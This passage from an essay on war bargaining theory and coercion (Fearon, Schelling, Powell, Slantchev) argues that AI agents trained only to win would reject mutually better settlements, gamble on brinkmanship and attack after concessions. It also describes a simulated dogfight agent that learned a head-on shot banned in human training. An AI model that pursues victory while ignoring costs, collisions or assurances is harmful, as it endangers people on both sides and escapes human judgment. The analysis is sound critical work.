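Other decisions in the same battle are less clearly zero-sum. Allied aircraft and torpedo boats afterwards attacked Japanese survivors on rafts and in the water. One justification was that rescued soldiers would soon be fighting again, and another was retaliation for Japanese fighters shooting at airmen who had bailed out. Killing survivors is zero-sum if all that matters is how many soldiers reach Lae. But it also affects how each side treats the other's men next time, and both might have been better off with a rule against it.

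Haywood's other battle was the Allied breakout from Normandy in 1944, when American forces pushed through a narrow gap near Avranches between the German army and the sea. Schellenberg also discusses the breakout in a chapter on games of pure conflict.

American officers have kept trying to use the method. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, considers the zero-sum assumptions close to those army staffs already make. He proposes ten steps for scoring the "military worth" of each outcome and tries them on the Tannenberg campaign of 1914. The enemy's payoff is the same score multiplied by −1, so opposed interests are an assumption of the method. A staff that fills in the table this way cannot learn from it that both sides would rather avoid one of the outcomes.

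Schelling himself accepted that some military problems are zero-sum and that planners can analyse them separately. Codes are one example, because one side wants to read the messages and the other wants to prevent that. Another is avoiding habits that an enemy could exploit, such as being unready every Sunday morning. Missile crews that open their silos before firing should do so at random times, so that the missiles are not all exposed at a predictable moment. He also included search and evasion. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing* studies a problem of this kind, in which one player divides ships and escorts among several routes and the other divides up submarines. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) studies a related problem in which each side repeatedly divides its aircraft among attacking enemy air forces, defending against them and supporting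 troops on the ground.

*AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre 2023) draws on contests like these to argue for game-playing agents. It describes a simulated dogfight, organised by DARPA, in which an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced fighter pilot 15–0. The agent often fired while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other, a shot that human pilots are not allowed to take in training because of the risk of collision. It learned to do this without being programmed to. Scharre also points to the StarCraft and Dota 2 agents, which had the same units and information as their opponents but won by commanding their units better. They could watch the whole map at once, waste almost nothing and time several attacks to land together. He thinks armies that trained agents for command and control might leave their rivals "demoralized and helpless".

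He also warns that the agents are brittle. OpenAI's researchers had to modify them each time Dota 2's developer changed the game, and a real enemy need not follow familiar rules. Even if the agents were not brittle, the evidence would cover only part of command. Speed, precision and coordination help a commander who already knows what to achieve. None of the games tested whether the agents could tell when an objective was no longer worth the losses.

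### Territory and relative position

The total amount of territory is fixed, so if A gains 100 square kilometres, B loses 100. But land is only part of the payoff. Deaths and wrecked towns count against both sides.

The two sides may also value the same land differently. Suppose a harbour is worth 8 to A and 3 to B, and a stretch of farmland is worth 2 to A and 7 to B. If A holds the farmland and B the harbour, A has 2 and B has 3. If they swap, A has 8 and B has 7, so both gain even though the amount of land hasn't changed.

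A more serious argument is that rivals care about relative position. A government may accept heavy losses if its rival loses more. Let a and b be the changes in A's and B's strength, and let w be how much each side minds a gain by the other compared with a loss of its own:

u_A = a − w × b

u_B = b − w × a

The payoffs add up to (1 − w)(a + b). If w = 1, each side cares only about the gap between them, and the total is always 0. A war in which each side loses 100 is then a draw, so the agent that scored ruin as 0 was right. If w = 0.9, the same war is worth −10 to each side, and both would rather avoid it. The common interest disappears only if the rivalry is complete and involves only two countries. If there is a third country, a war that leaves the two rivals level with each other can leave both behind it.

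### When a local contest counts as zero-sum

A planner who analyses one battle separately still has to allow for the rest of the war, because the battle may use fuel or aircraft needed elsewhere. Schelling defines costs as the way to count those effects without analysing every other battle. If the whole war is zero-sum, the enemy's costs are gains for the planner's side, so a planner can reasonably reward a plan for imposing them, given a suitable exchange rate between the two sides' losses. The TigerClaw reward, for example, weighted the loss of one enemy unit the same as the loss of one friendly unit.

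Outside a zero-sum war, the enemy's costs can be a very poor measure of our own gains. In Schelling's example, an enemy wants 50 missiles to survive an attack. He plans to buy 100 partly protected missiles at $1 each, of which an attack would destroy half. We then develop a device that would let our attack destroy 75 of them. He could respond by buying 50 fully protected missiles at $2.20 each or, if they were available, 200 exposed missiles at $0.55 each, of which he would expect 50 to survive. Either option costs him $110, which is $10 more than his original plan. But the first reduces the number of missiles he could launch in a surprise attack from 100 to 50, while the second raises it to 200, which is likely to be much worse for us. A reward that counted only the extra $10 would be the same in both cases.

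Schelling's discussion suggests four conditions for treating a local contest as zero-sum:

- The two sides are using a fixed set of resources, or the planner has a reliable way to price what the contest takes from the rest of the war.
- Neither side is using the contest to influence what the other intends to do.
- If the prize will be useful in later bargaining, both sides recognise it as an advantage to whoever gets it, and they value that later bargaining in the same way.
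- Neither side can make its later behaviour depend on how the other fights this contest.

An air duel in the middle of a large war can come close to meeting all four. Both aircraft are already there, neither pilot is trying to persuade the other, control of the air helps whichever side gets it, and neither government is likely to change its policy because of how one pilot flew. But a head-on shot risks a collision that kills both pilots, which both presumably rank last. Schelling thought that any operation involving live people was a mixed-motive game for this reason. He mentions a general who told his tank crews to open fire before they were in range, because enemy soldiers with their heads down were as useful to him as dead ones.

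If neither aircraft has a pilot, each side loses one machine in a collision. The duel is then nearly zero-sum, provided the two sides value the machines about equally and can replace them about as easily. But if the same two aircraft meet over a disputed border in peacetime, shooting one down may change what the other government does next, and the duel can no longer be judged separately from the dispute.

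A strike on a capital meets almost none of the conditions for a zero-sum contest. It is often meant to change the enemy government's intentions, and it will probably change them even if the attacker only wanted to destroy a headquarters. The enemy can choose its reply based on what the bombs hit, including whether to strike the attacker's capital. The two sides may also disagree about who has gained. The attacker may think that killing the enemy's leaders brings victory closer, and then find that nobody is left who can order the enemy army to stop. If each side destroys the other's capital, the result is the outcome in the last row of the table.

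Parts of the operation can still be zero-sum. Schelling did not consider bombing Japan's civilians a zero-sum strategy. But once American commanders had decided to burn Tokyo, they had every reason to do it with as little risk and effort as possible, and could plan each flight as a zero-sum problem. An agent that maximizes its chance of success could plan the bombers' route past the air defences. Someone else would have to decide whether to send the bombers, and whether to call them back if the enemy offered terms while they were in the air.

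## The bargaining range and the price of victory

To judge an offer of terms, a government has to compare it with what it can expect from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) provides the standard model for this comparison. It treats war as a lottery in which both sides suffer losses, whoever wins.

### War as a costly lottery

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them. It might be a stretch of territory, in which case a share of 0.6 means that A holds 60% of it. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both as fractions of the prize's value. On average, then,

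A's payoff from war = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

B's payoff from war = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB = 1 − p − cB

Suppose they could instead agree to give A a share x and leave 1 − x for B. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Every share between those two limits is better for both sides than fighting. These shares make up the bargaining range, and its width is

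(p + cB) − (p − cA) = cA + cB

The chance of winning moves the bargaining range up or down, but the range exists whether the sides are evenly matched or one is far stronger, as long as fighting costs something.

In Fearon's example, two players have $100 to divide, and either can force a fight. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Any division that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

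An explanation of a war has to show why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting, or could not rely on one. It is not enough to say, as is common, that the leaders expected to gain more than the war would cost. In Fearon's example, each player expects to come out of a fight $30 ahead, yet both would be better off splitting the money. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe asking why bargaining failed as a change in the basic question, which used to be what a state hoped to gain from victory.

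The derivation assumes that p has some true value, even if neither side knows it. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling, so that half the prize for certain is at least as good as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks few leaders have preferred the gamble, though Hitler may have. Finally, it assumes that the sides can divide the prize, or can make up the difference with money or concessions on something else.

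### Two campaigns for the same prize

Fearon's A has only one way to fight. Now give it a choice between a limited campaign and a full one:

| | Limited campaign | Full campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning (p) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A's costs (cA) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B's costs (cB) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A's payoff from fighting | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| B's payoff from fighting | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to this war | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.95 |

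An agent that maximizes its chance of winning picks the full campaign, because that raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.75. This choice leaves A with 0.35 instead of 0.50. The extra 0.15 in the chance of winning is worth 0.15 of the prize, but the full campaign adds 0.30 to A's losses.

Before the fighting starts, B offers A a share of 0.55 and would keep 0.45. Both sides would get more from this settlement than from either campaign. An agent that maximized A's payoff would accept, or perhaps ask for a little more. The win-maximizer has no reason to accept, because a settlement isn't a win. If its designers score a settlement as a draw, the settlement is worth 0 to the agent and the full campaign is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The agent would turn down 99% of the prize for the same reason. Fighting the full campaign instead of settling leaves A worse off by 0.20 and B by 0.40.

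The designers could instead score a settlement by the share that A receives. The agent would then hold out for more than 0.75, since it still ignores the costs of fighting. B would concede up to 0.95 to avoid the full campaign, so a deal is still possible. But if B uses the same kind of agent, that agent holds out for more than 0.25, and no division can satisfy both. The bargaining range consists of the two sides' costs of fighting, so it disappears if neither agent counts them.

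### Threatening the full campaign

Fighting the full campaign would be bad for A, but threatening it could be useful. B will concede at most 0.70 if it expects the limited campaign, but up to 0.95 if it expects the full one. A might therefore demand 0.80 and threaten the full campaign if B refuses.

If B refused, A would get 0.50 from the limited campaign or 0.35 from the full one, so it would fight the limited campaign. B can foresee this. Conceding 0.80 would leave B with 0.20, and refusing would bring it 0.30, so it refuses.

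The threat can work even if A is not certain to carry it out. Let q be the probability that A would launch the full campaign. Refusing is worth 0.05q + 0.30(1 − q) to B, which is less than 0.20 when q is above 0.4. A could therefore get much better terms by persuading B that the full campaign was about as likely as not.

A win-maximizer would make this threat easy to believe, because it would launch the full campaign. But unless somebody stopped it, it would also launch the campaign if B conceded the 0.80, so B would have no reason to concede.

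### When the two objectives agree

If every plan has the same costs and no settlement is available, A's payoff is p minus a fixed amount, so the plan with the highest p also has the highest payoff.

Even when plans differ in cost, ranking them by their worth to A can give the same order as ranking them by win rate, if A values the prize enough. The model counts costs as fractions of that value. If the prize were worth twice as much to A and the campaigns cost the same lives and money, cA would fall to 0.05 for the limited campaign and 0.20 for the full one. Both would then be worth 0.55 of the prize. If A valued the prize even more, the full campaign would be the better war. The win rates are 0.60 and 0.75 in every case, so A cannot tell from them which campaign is better. However much A values the prize, some settlement is still better for both sides than the full campaign, as long as that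 campaign costs them something.

A negotiator still needs to know p, A's chance of winning the limited campaign. If p rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and the costs stay the same, both ends of the bargaining range rise by 0.05. A network trained to forecast results, as AlphaZero's was, might supply a good estimate of p, but a bad estimate can prevent a settlement. If A wrongly puts its chance at 0.85 while B correctly puts it at 0.60, A will hold out for more than 0.75 and B will concede no more than 0.70. In general, no deal is acceptable to both sides when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than cA + cB, which is 0.20 here.

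The estimate has to cover every plan A might use, including those a win-maximizer would reject. An agent trained only to win would seldom fight the limited campaign, so its forecast for that campaign could be poor. The agent would also need separate forecasts of the costs.

### Private information

So far, A has known B's costs. Suppose A now knows only that they lie between 0 and 0.20, with every value equally likely. A can still win the limited campaign with probability 0.60, at a cost of 0.10. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

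| A's demand | Chance that B fights | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.50 ≈ 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.60 |

A does best by demanding 0.65 and accepting a one-in-four risk of war. Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, some risk is worth taking if A's own costs are low enough (below 0.20 in this example). The two sides may therefore fight even though both reason correctly and agree about who would probably win.

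A cannot learn B's costs of fighting by asking, because a B with high costs could claim low ones without losing anything and would then face a smaller demand. Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and he meant it. The Germans largely discounted this warning because they expected Russia to talk that way whatever it intended. Their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Warnings are more credible when the sender loses something by making them, though some of these warnings, such as mobilizing troops, can themselves bring war closer.

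States also keep secrets about p. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, and Russia might have accepted one if it had known what Japan knew. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and revealing how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

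Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In the usual models, a state that knew exactly what its adversary required would always concede it, because it would lose less by conceding than by fighting. Powell contrasts this with Britain in 1939, where the government became more willing to fight Hitler as it became surer of what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Private information also explains very long wars poorly, because the two sides usually know each other well after a few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

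### Commitment problems

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight because one cannot trust the other to keep a deal. For example, A might be growing stronger in the limited campaign, where both costs are 0.10. Its chance of winning is 0.60 this year and will be 0.80 from next year on. The prize is a province that yields income every year, and this year's income is a tenth of its total value.

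If B fights now, it gets 0.30. If it waits, A will be able to demand 0.90 of everything that comes later, because B's payoff from war will have fallen to 0.10. To prevent an attack, A can offer B at most all of this year's income. B would then get 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19, which is less than 0.30, so it attacks now.

Both would be better off if A could commit to giving B 35% of the province's income permanently. B would get 0.35 instead of 0.30, and A would get 0.65 instead of 0.50. But next year A will have reason to demand more, and no court can make it keep its word. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. He thinks German leaders had a similar worry about Russia's growing army in 1914, though he doubts that this worry alone caused the war.

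An advantage in striking first can also make a deal unsafe. Suppose A wins with a probability of 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.50 if B does, with costs still at 0.10 each. A will refrain from attacking only if it has at least 0.65 of the prize, and B will refrain only if A has no more than 0.60. No division satisfies both, even though many would leave both better off than a war. Fearon doubts this extreme case has occurred often, because states have usually lived at peace for years with the weapons that supposedly made peace impossible. He thinks a first-strike advantage more likely narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve.

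The prize itself may also add to its holder's strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell shows that this kind of dispute shares a mechanism with preventive wars and first-strike advantages. Power can shift so far and so fast that the side about to gain cannot offer the other side enough in advance to make up for it.

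### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes are hard to divide. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. If A and B were fighting the limited campaign over such a prize, giving it to B would leave A with 0, less than the 0.50 it expects from war, and giving it to A would leave B with 0, less than its 0.30. Neither outcome is in the bargaining range, so war seems to follow.

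Fearon accepted that indivisible issues could logically explain war but doubted that they explained many wars. States can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. They could also take turns or draw lots, and he mentioned that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Nobody seems to have proposed that two princes rule Spain in alternate years, but Fearon attributed that more to custom and domestic politics than to a throne being impossible to share.

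Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation. War over an indivisible prize already works like a lottery, with a 60% chance for A and a 40% chance for B, except that each side loses 0.10 by fighting. If they held the same lottery without the war, A would expect 0.60 instead of 0.50, and B 0.40 instead of 0.30. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 0.30 from fighting, so it would have no reason to honour the result. A can foresee this, so the lottery cannot settle the dispute unless somebody can enforce the result. On Powell's account, war between rational states therefore has two basic explanations, private information and commitment problems.

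### Laboratory tests

Historians cannot rerun a war with different odds or costs, so researchers have tested the model on people playing for money. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested Fearon's model of preventive war on 72 students. In each pair, player A proposed how to divide a prize worth 1 point ($1), and player B accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost each player 0.2 points and started a lottery for the prize in that round and all later ones. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards.

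After each round, half the students had a 30% chance of playing another, and the other half had a 70% chance. At 30%, the model predicts that A will offer B 0.73 in the first round and that B will accept. At 70%, B has so much to lose later that it should reject any first offer. Once the players had some experience, the 30% group rejected 51% of first offers and the 70% group rejected 63%. The difference is in the predicted direction but is weak evidence by itself (one-sided p = .08). It was clearer among offers of at least half the prize, where the rates were 45% and 61%.

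The 51% is far from the predicted zero, partly because A's offers averaged only 0.63, while under the model B should reject anything below 0.73. The players in A's role seem to have misjudged what B needed, although their average offer had risen from 0.56 as they gained experience. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) also found that people chose risky conflict more often when the future mattered more.

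*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the commitment problem more directly. The game has two stages, each with a prize of 1. At each stage, a rising player makes an offer, and a declining player accepts or fights. The winner of a fight takes both prizes, and fighting costs each player C. If the declining player's chance of winning at the first stage is P, fighting then is worth 2P − C to that player. The rising player can credibly offer no more than the whole first prize, so the model predicts war whenever 2P − C is more than 1.

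In one version, the rising player could commit in advance to its second offer. This removes the commitment problem, so the model predicts peace. Wars became less frequent, but by much less than the model predicts. They also became less frequent when players could chat beforehand or stayed in the same pairs from game to game. When fighting was very expensive, wars almost disappeared, provided the rising player offered as much as it could at the first stage. Miettinen (2019) likewise found less disagreement when escalation cost more, as expected if higher costs widen the bargaining range. But players in that experiment escalated more often when the outcome was riskier, which is hard to reconcile with a model whose players dislike risk.

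The model also predicts that unequal strength changes the terms of a settlement but not the chance of reaching one. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) tested this with 288 people. Players who failed to agree entered a contest in which each bought effort to raise their chance of winning the prize. The two players' prices for a unit of effort were 4 and 5 in some pairs, and 2 and 7 in others. In theory, the larger gap gives the player with the lower price a 78% chance of winning.

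Some pairs received a proposed division that matched their strengths and fought unless both players accepted it. The larger gap in strength made no significant difference to how often these pairs fought, as the model predicts. In other pairs, each player named a demand, and they fought if the two demands added up to more than the prize. The larger gap led to more conflict among these pairs. In every version of the game, some pairs fought. When a division was proposed, the weaker player refused it more often than the stronger one. With the large gap, a weaker player who refused turned down 22% of the prize for a contest worth about 5% on average. Herbst and colleagues suggest that such players may give up money for a small chance of ending up ahead.

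These experiments support the direction of the effects the model predicts more than its predictions of certain peace or certain war. Tingley, Abbink, Herbst and their colleagues all told the players how strong each side was, so their results are relevant to commitment but barely to private information.

### States as single players

The model gives each state one set of payoffs and assumes that the state reasons correctly. Lake and Wan regard doubts about leaders' rationality as the main challenge to the bargaining theory of war, and Fearon himself supplied some evidence for those doubts. If secret information about military strength often mattered, a rational government that saw its adversary stand firm should conclude that the adversary was probably stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they often changed their minds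 about an adversary's resolve. Disagreements about who would win may therefore owe more to the difficulty of predicting a war, or to wishful thinking, than to secrets.

A state also contains people who want different things. Powell describes how factions within a country can cause a foreign war when power is shifting between them and neither can trust the other to share fairly later. This war would not happen if the state were a single player.

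Leaders also often escape most of the costs of the wars they order. Fearon set this problem aside, though he considered it very important in practice. Suppose A's leader bears only a tenth of A's costs. The limited campaign is then worth 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 to the leader, and the full campaign is worth 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. If B's leader also bears only a tenth of B's costs, B will concede at most 0.77 to avoid the full campaign, so the width of the bargaining range shrinks from 0.60 to 0.06. Like the agent that maximizes its chance of winning, A's leader would choose the full campaign and turn down the offer of 0.55.

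## Coercion: threats, signals of resolve and assurances

State A could get more from B by threatening the full campaign than by fighting it, provided B believed that A would carry out the campaign if B refused and would not if B conceded. Schelling contrasts this kind of coercion with brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966).

### Brute force and the power to hurt

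Brute force depends on strength, and Schelling points out that it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Hurting works only on a victim who has something to lose, and it gains nothing directly. Revenge aside, its only use is to make people change their behaviour to avoid more of it.

The same act, with the same casualties, can be either brute force or coercion, depending on its aim. At Verdun in 1916 the German army set out to kill French soldiers in huge numbers. This was brute force if it wanted to remove them as a military obstacle, but coercion if it wanted to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable, so that France would give up.

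The measure of success is different, though, as Schelling shows with prisons. A prison meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds when it holds many of them, while one meant to deter crime succeeds when it holds few. The TigerClaw agent learned from a measure of the first kind. It earned 10 points for each enemy unit it destroyed and would have earned none for a unit that withdrew after a warning.

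Brute force also cannot make an enemy do anything. A police officer who knocks a man out has to carry him to jail, but an arm lock that hurts only when the man resists makes him walk there. The American army took Mexico City by force in 1847, but the United States got what it wanted from the war by trading the city back.

Schelling adds that opposing strengths cancel, while pain and grief do not. Only one of two armies can overpower the other, but two countries can hurt each other terribly, and neither suffers less because the other suffers too. A score in which equal losses cancel out therefore suits a contest of strength better than one in which each side tries to hurt the other.

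*Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that military professionals are uncomfortable thinking of war as coercion. They believe they should hold the initiative and dominate the enemy, and few of them regard killing and dying as a form of communication.

### A game of punishment

A small game shows why coercion needs interests that partly coincide. A coercer demands something worth 2. If the target complies, the coercer gains 2 and the target loses 2. The coercer then decides whether to punish, which costs the target 3 and the coercer 1. The coercer's payoff comes first:

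| | Coercer holds back | Coercer punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Target complies** | 2, −2 | 1, −5 |
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −1, −3 |

If the target expects to be punished only if it refuses, it complies, since refusing would give it −3 and complying gives it −2. It can rely on being left alone after complying, because the coercer gets 2 by holding back and only 1 by punishing.

Now suppose that punishing pays the coercer 3 instead of costing it 1:

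| | Coercer holds back | Coercer punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Target complies** | 2, −2 | 5, −5 |
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |

The payoffs in every cell now add up to zero. The coercer gains 3 by punishing, whatever the target does, so it always punishes. The target loses 5 if it complies and 3 if it refuses, so it has no reason to comply.

Coercion cannot work in a zero-sum game, whatever the payoffs. A threat can work only if the target would rather comply and be left alone than refuse and be punished. The demand is worth making only if the coercer also prefers that outcome, since otherwise it would be hoping for a refusal. But in a zero-sum game, if one side prefers one outcome to another, the other side prefers the reverse. Schelling made the same point without using a game when he wrote that if the enemy's pain were our greatest delight, we would simply go ahead and hurt him.

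In the first game, the coercer gets 0 by holding back after a refusal and −1 by punishing, so a target that thinks ahead will expect no punishment and refuse. Because punishing leaves the coercer worse off, its promise to spare a compliant target is believable, but its threat is hard to believe. The coercer has to find a way to commit itself to punishing refusal without also committing itself to punishing compliance.

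### Commitments, messages and poker

In the first game, the coercer would gain 2 if it could bind itself to punish a refusal, and only a refusal. In a zero-sum game, announcing a binding commitment never helps a player, because by the minimax theorem the opponent can hold the player to the value of the game, which the player could guarantee without committing. The commitment can even help the opponent, as it would if Holmes told Moriarty where he was getting off the train.

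Holmes can't gain by sending Moriarty a message either, because any response that was better for Holmes would be worse for Moriarty, who should therefore ignore the message. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces research on diplomatic messages back to a more general result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that messages with nothing to back them up can convey more precise information when the two sides' interests are closer together.

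Good poker players bluff at a rate that keeps their bets from giving away too much about their cards. Poker may look like an exception because these bluffs influence people. Suppose a player bets £100 into a £100 pot. An opponent who calls (matches the bet) wins £200 if it is a bluff and loses £100 if it isn't. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling breaks even on average, and the opponent cannot gain by always calling or always folding. A player with the best hand hopes the opponent will suspect a bluff, call and lose.

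A government that really would fight has the opposite problem, because if its adversary suspects a bluff and refuses, the two end up in a war that both wanted to avoid. Such a government needs its adversary to be able to tell it apart from one that is bluffing, whereas an agent that learns poker by self-play learns to make its strong hands look like weak ones.

### Costly signals

Words alone may not convince an adversary, as Russia found in July 1914. A resolved government has to do something a bluffer would not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal.

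The first is to sink costs, which means spending something that can't be recovered whatever happens next. Suppose a resolved government values a concession at 5 and a bluffer values it at 2. If each spends 3 on a military exercise and the target then concedes, the resolved government gains 2 overall and the bluffer loses 1. A bluffer would not pay for the exercise, so the target can treat it as evidence of resolve.

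The second is to tie one's hands, which means raising one's own losses from backing down. In the first punishment game, suppose the coercer's leader publicly pledges to punish a refusal, and would lose 2 in support at home by breaking the pledge. After a refusal, the leader now loses 2 by holding back and 1 by punishing, so the leader will punish. The target foresees this and complies. The leader then loses nothing by pledging, because the pledge never has to be broken. But if the target is tougher than it looks, and would lose only 1 from punishment, it refuses. The leader then has to carry out a punishment that leaves both sides worse off.

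In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands carries a higher risk of war. They never bluff with either signal. Fearon found the absence of bluffing puzzling because the reasoning behind it is plausible but does not seem to hold in every real case.

One reason may be that real military moves have both effects at once. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens, but also raises the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. In his model, a defender holding some territory decides how much to spend on mobilization. A challenger then decides whether to mobilize too, and how far. Each side can then give way or fight.

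In one example, the territory is worth 0.5 to the challenger, out of a maximum of 1, and the defender knows this. The best the defender could get from a war is −0.02, so at first it would rather hand over the territory, for a payoff of 0, than fight. But once it has spent 0.37 on mobilization, giving way would leave it with −0.37, while fighting would leave it with −0.05 or better. Its threat to fight is now credible, so the challenger drops its claim.

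If the defender doesn't know how much the challenger wants the territory, the same method can lead to war. The defender then spends only about 0.25, which is too little to make this challenger back down, but enough that the challenger would rather fight than spend what it would take to make the defender back down. Both sides have credible threats and both know it, but each still prefers war to backing down.

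Slantchev's defender also sometimes does better by conceding the territory more often. When fighting would cost the challenger 0.25, the defender spends 0.50 and has a less than 1% chance of having to concede. When fighting would cost the challenger 0.35, the challenger is less likely to mobilize heavily, and the defender cuts its spending to 0.07. This leaves the defender open to bluffs and it concedes 67% of the time, but its average payoff rises from 0.11 to 0.13. An agent rewarded only for keeping the territory would have no reason to cut its spending.

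*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of signal. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due later, such as the upkeep of a base in an ally's country. Reducible costs are ones the sender has already paid but can partly recover by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

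Some threats are so terrible that hardly any signal could make them believable. For these cases, Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance", also known as brinkmanship. Suppose two nuclear powers dispute a port worth 4 to the coercer and 2 to the target, and each would lose 100 in a war. Nobody will believe a threat to start that war on purpose, but the coercer can send warships to the harbour mouth, where each day brings a 3% chance that a collision or a misread order will start it anyway.

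Even if the target were sure the ships would leave after one day, it would lose 3 on average by holding out, compared with 2 by giving up the port. The coercer runs the same risk. If it expects the target to give in by the end of the day, its expected gain from sending the ships is 0.97 × 4 − 0.03 × 100 = 0.88. The crisis becomes a contest over who will accept more risk, although Slantchev notes Powell's finding that the side willing to run the greatest risk does not necessarily get the best bargain.

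An agent that scores a win as 1 and mutual ruin as a draw would be dangerous in such a contest. It would value sending the ships at 0.97, no matter how little the port was worth.

### Concealment and display

A commander has good reason to hide new weapons when expecting to fight, but often has good reason to show them when hoping to coerce. In the limited campaign described earlier, A wins with a probability of 0.60 and each side's costs are 0.10. Suppose A has secretly built a new weapon. Using it by surprise would raise A's chance of winning to 0.85, but if B knew about the weapon and prepared for it, the chance would rise only to 0.70.

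As long as the weapon is secret, B thinks A's chance of winning is 0.60 and will concede no more than 0.70 of the prize. A expects 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 from a war, so it fights. If A reveals the weapon, B will concede up to 0.80, which is more than A expects from the war. B would then keep 0.20 instead of the 0.05 it could expect from the war. An agent that maximizes its chance of winning would keep the weapon hidden, because revealing it lowers that chance from 0.85 to 0.70.

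Hiding the capability is sometimes right for A as well. If B's preparations would bring A's chance of winning below 0.65, B would concede less than 0.75, and A would do better to keep the secret and fight. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, who have studied how the United States handled secret capabilities in the Cold War, similarly argue that the choice depends on how easily the adversary could counter the capability once it knew about it, and on whether the state has other means of doing the same job.

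Slantchev later modelled this dilemma too, and found that a strong state may pretend to be weak before a war. His example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China warned the United States not to send its forces into North Korea, but then moved its own troops across the border in secret. The secrecy gave China surprise on the battlefield, but it also hid the evidence most likely to convince the Americans that the warning was serious.

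Displaying a weapon shows only what a state can do. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, writes that fighting abroad is a military act, but persuading others that one would fight abroad at great sacrifice and risk also requires having the intention and communicating it. An agent's forecast of a battle's result gives no information about that intention or whether it has been communicated.

### Assurances

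A threat also needs an assurance, which is a promise to hold back if the target complies. In the first punishment game the target could rely on this, but real targets often cannot. Let t be the probability that the coercer punishes a refusal and a the probability that it punishes the target even after compliance. Complying then costs the target 2 + 3a on average, and refusing costs it 3t. The target complies if

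t − a > 2/3

Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. If t is 0.9 and a is 0.1, the difference is 0.8 and the target complies. If the coercer becomes more powerful, t might rise to 1 and a to 0.4. The threat is now certain, but the difference has fallen to 0.6 and the target refuses.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power often has this double effect. A strong state can more easily carry out its threats, but it can also more easily come back with another demand. They do not claim that the second effect is always larger. They suggest that a strong state can counter it by building a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping the bargains it has forced on others. After defeating Austria in 1866, for example, Bismarck took no Austrian territory, and he later reassured Germany's neighbours with a series of treaties.

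Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American government would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up the weapons it accused him of having, so he had little to gain by complying. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, repeatedly asked for such a promise that year and got it before he dismantled his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States took part in the military intervention against him, which will presumably make other rulers less willing to trust such promises.

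An agent trained only to win has trouble giving assurances because it would attack even after a concession. If the concession weakens the target, the agent has more reason to attack. It also can't earn a reputation for restraint during training if its opponent doesn't remember earlier games.

### Threats since 1918

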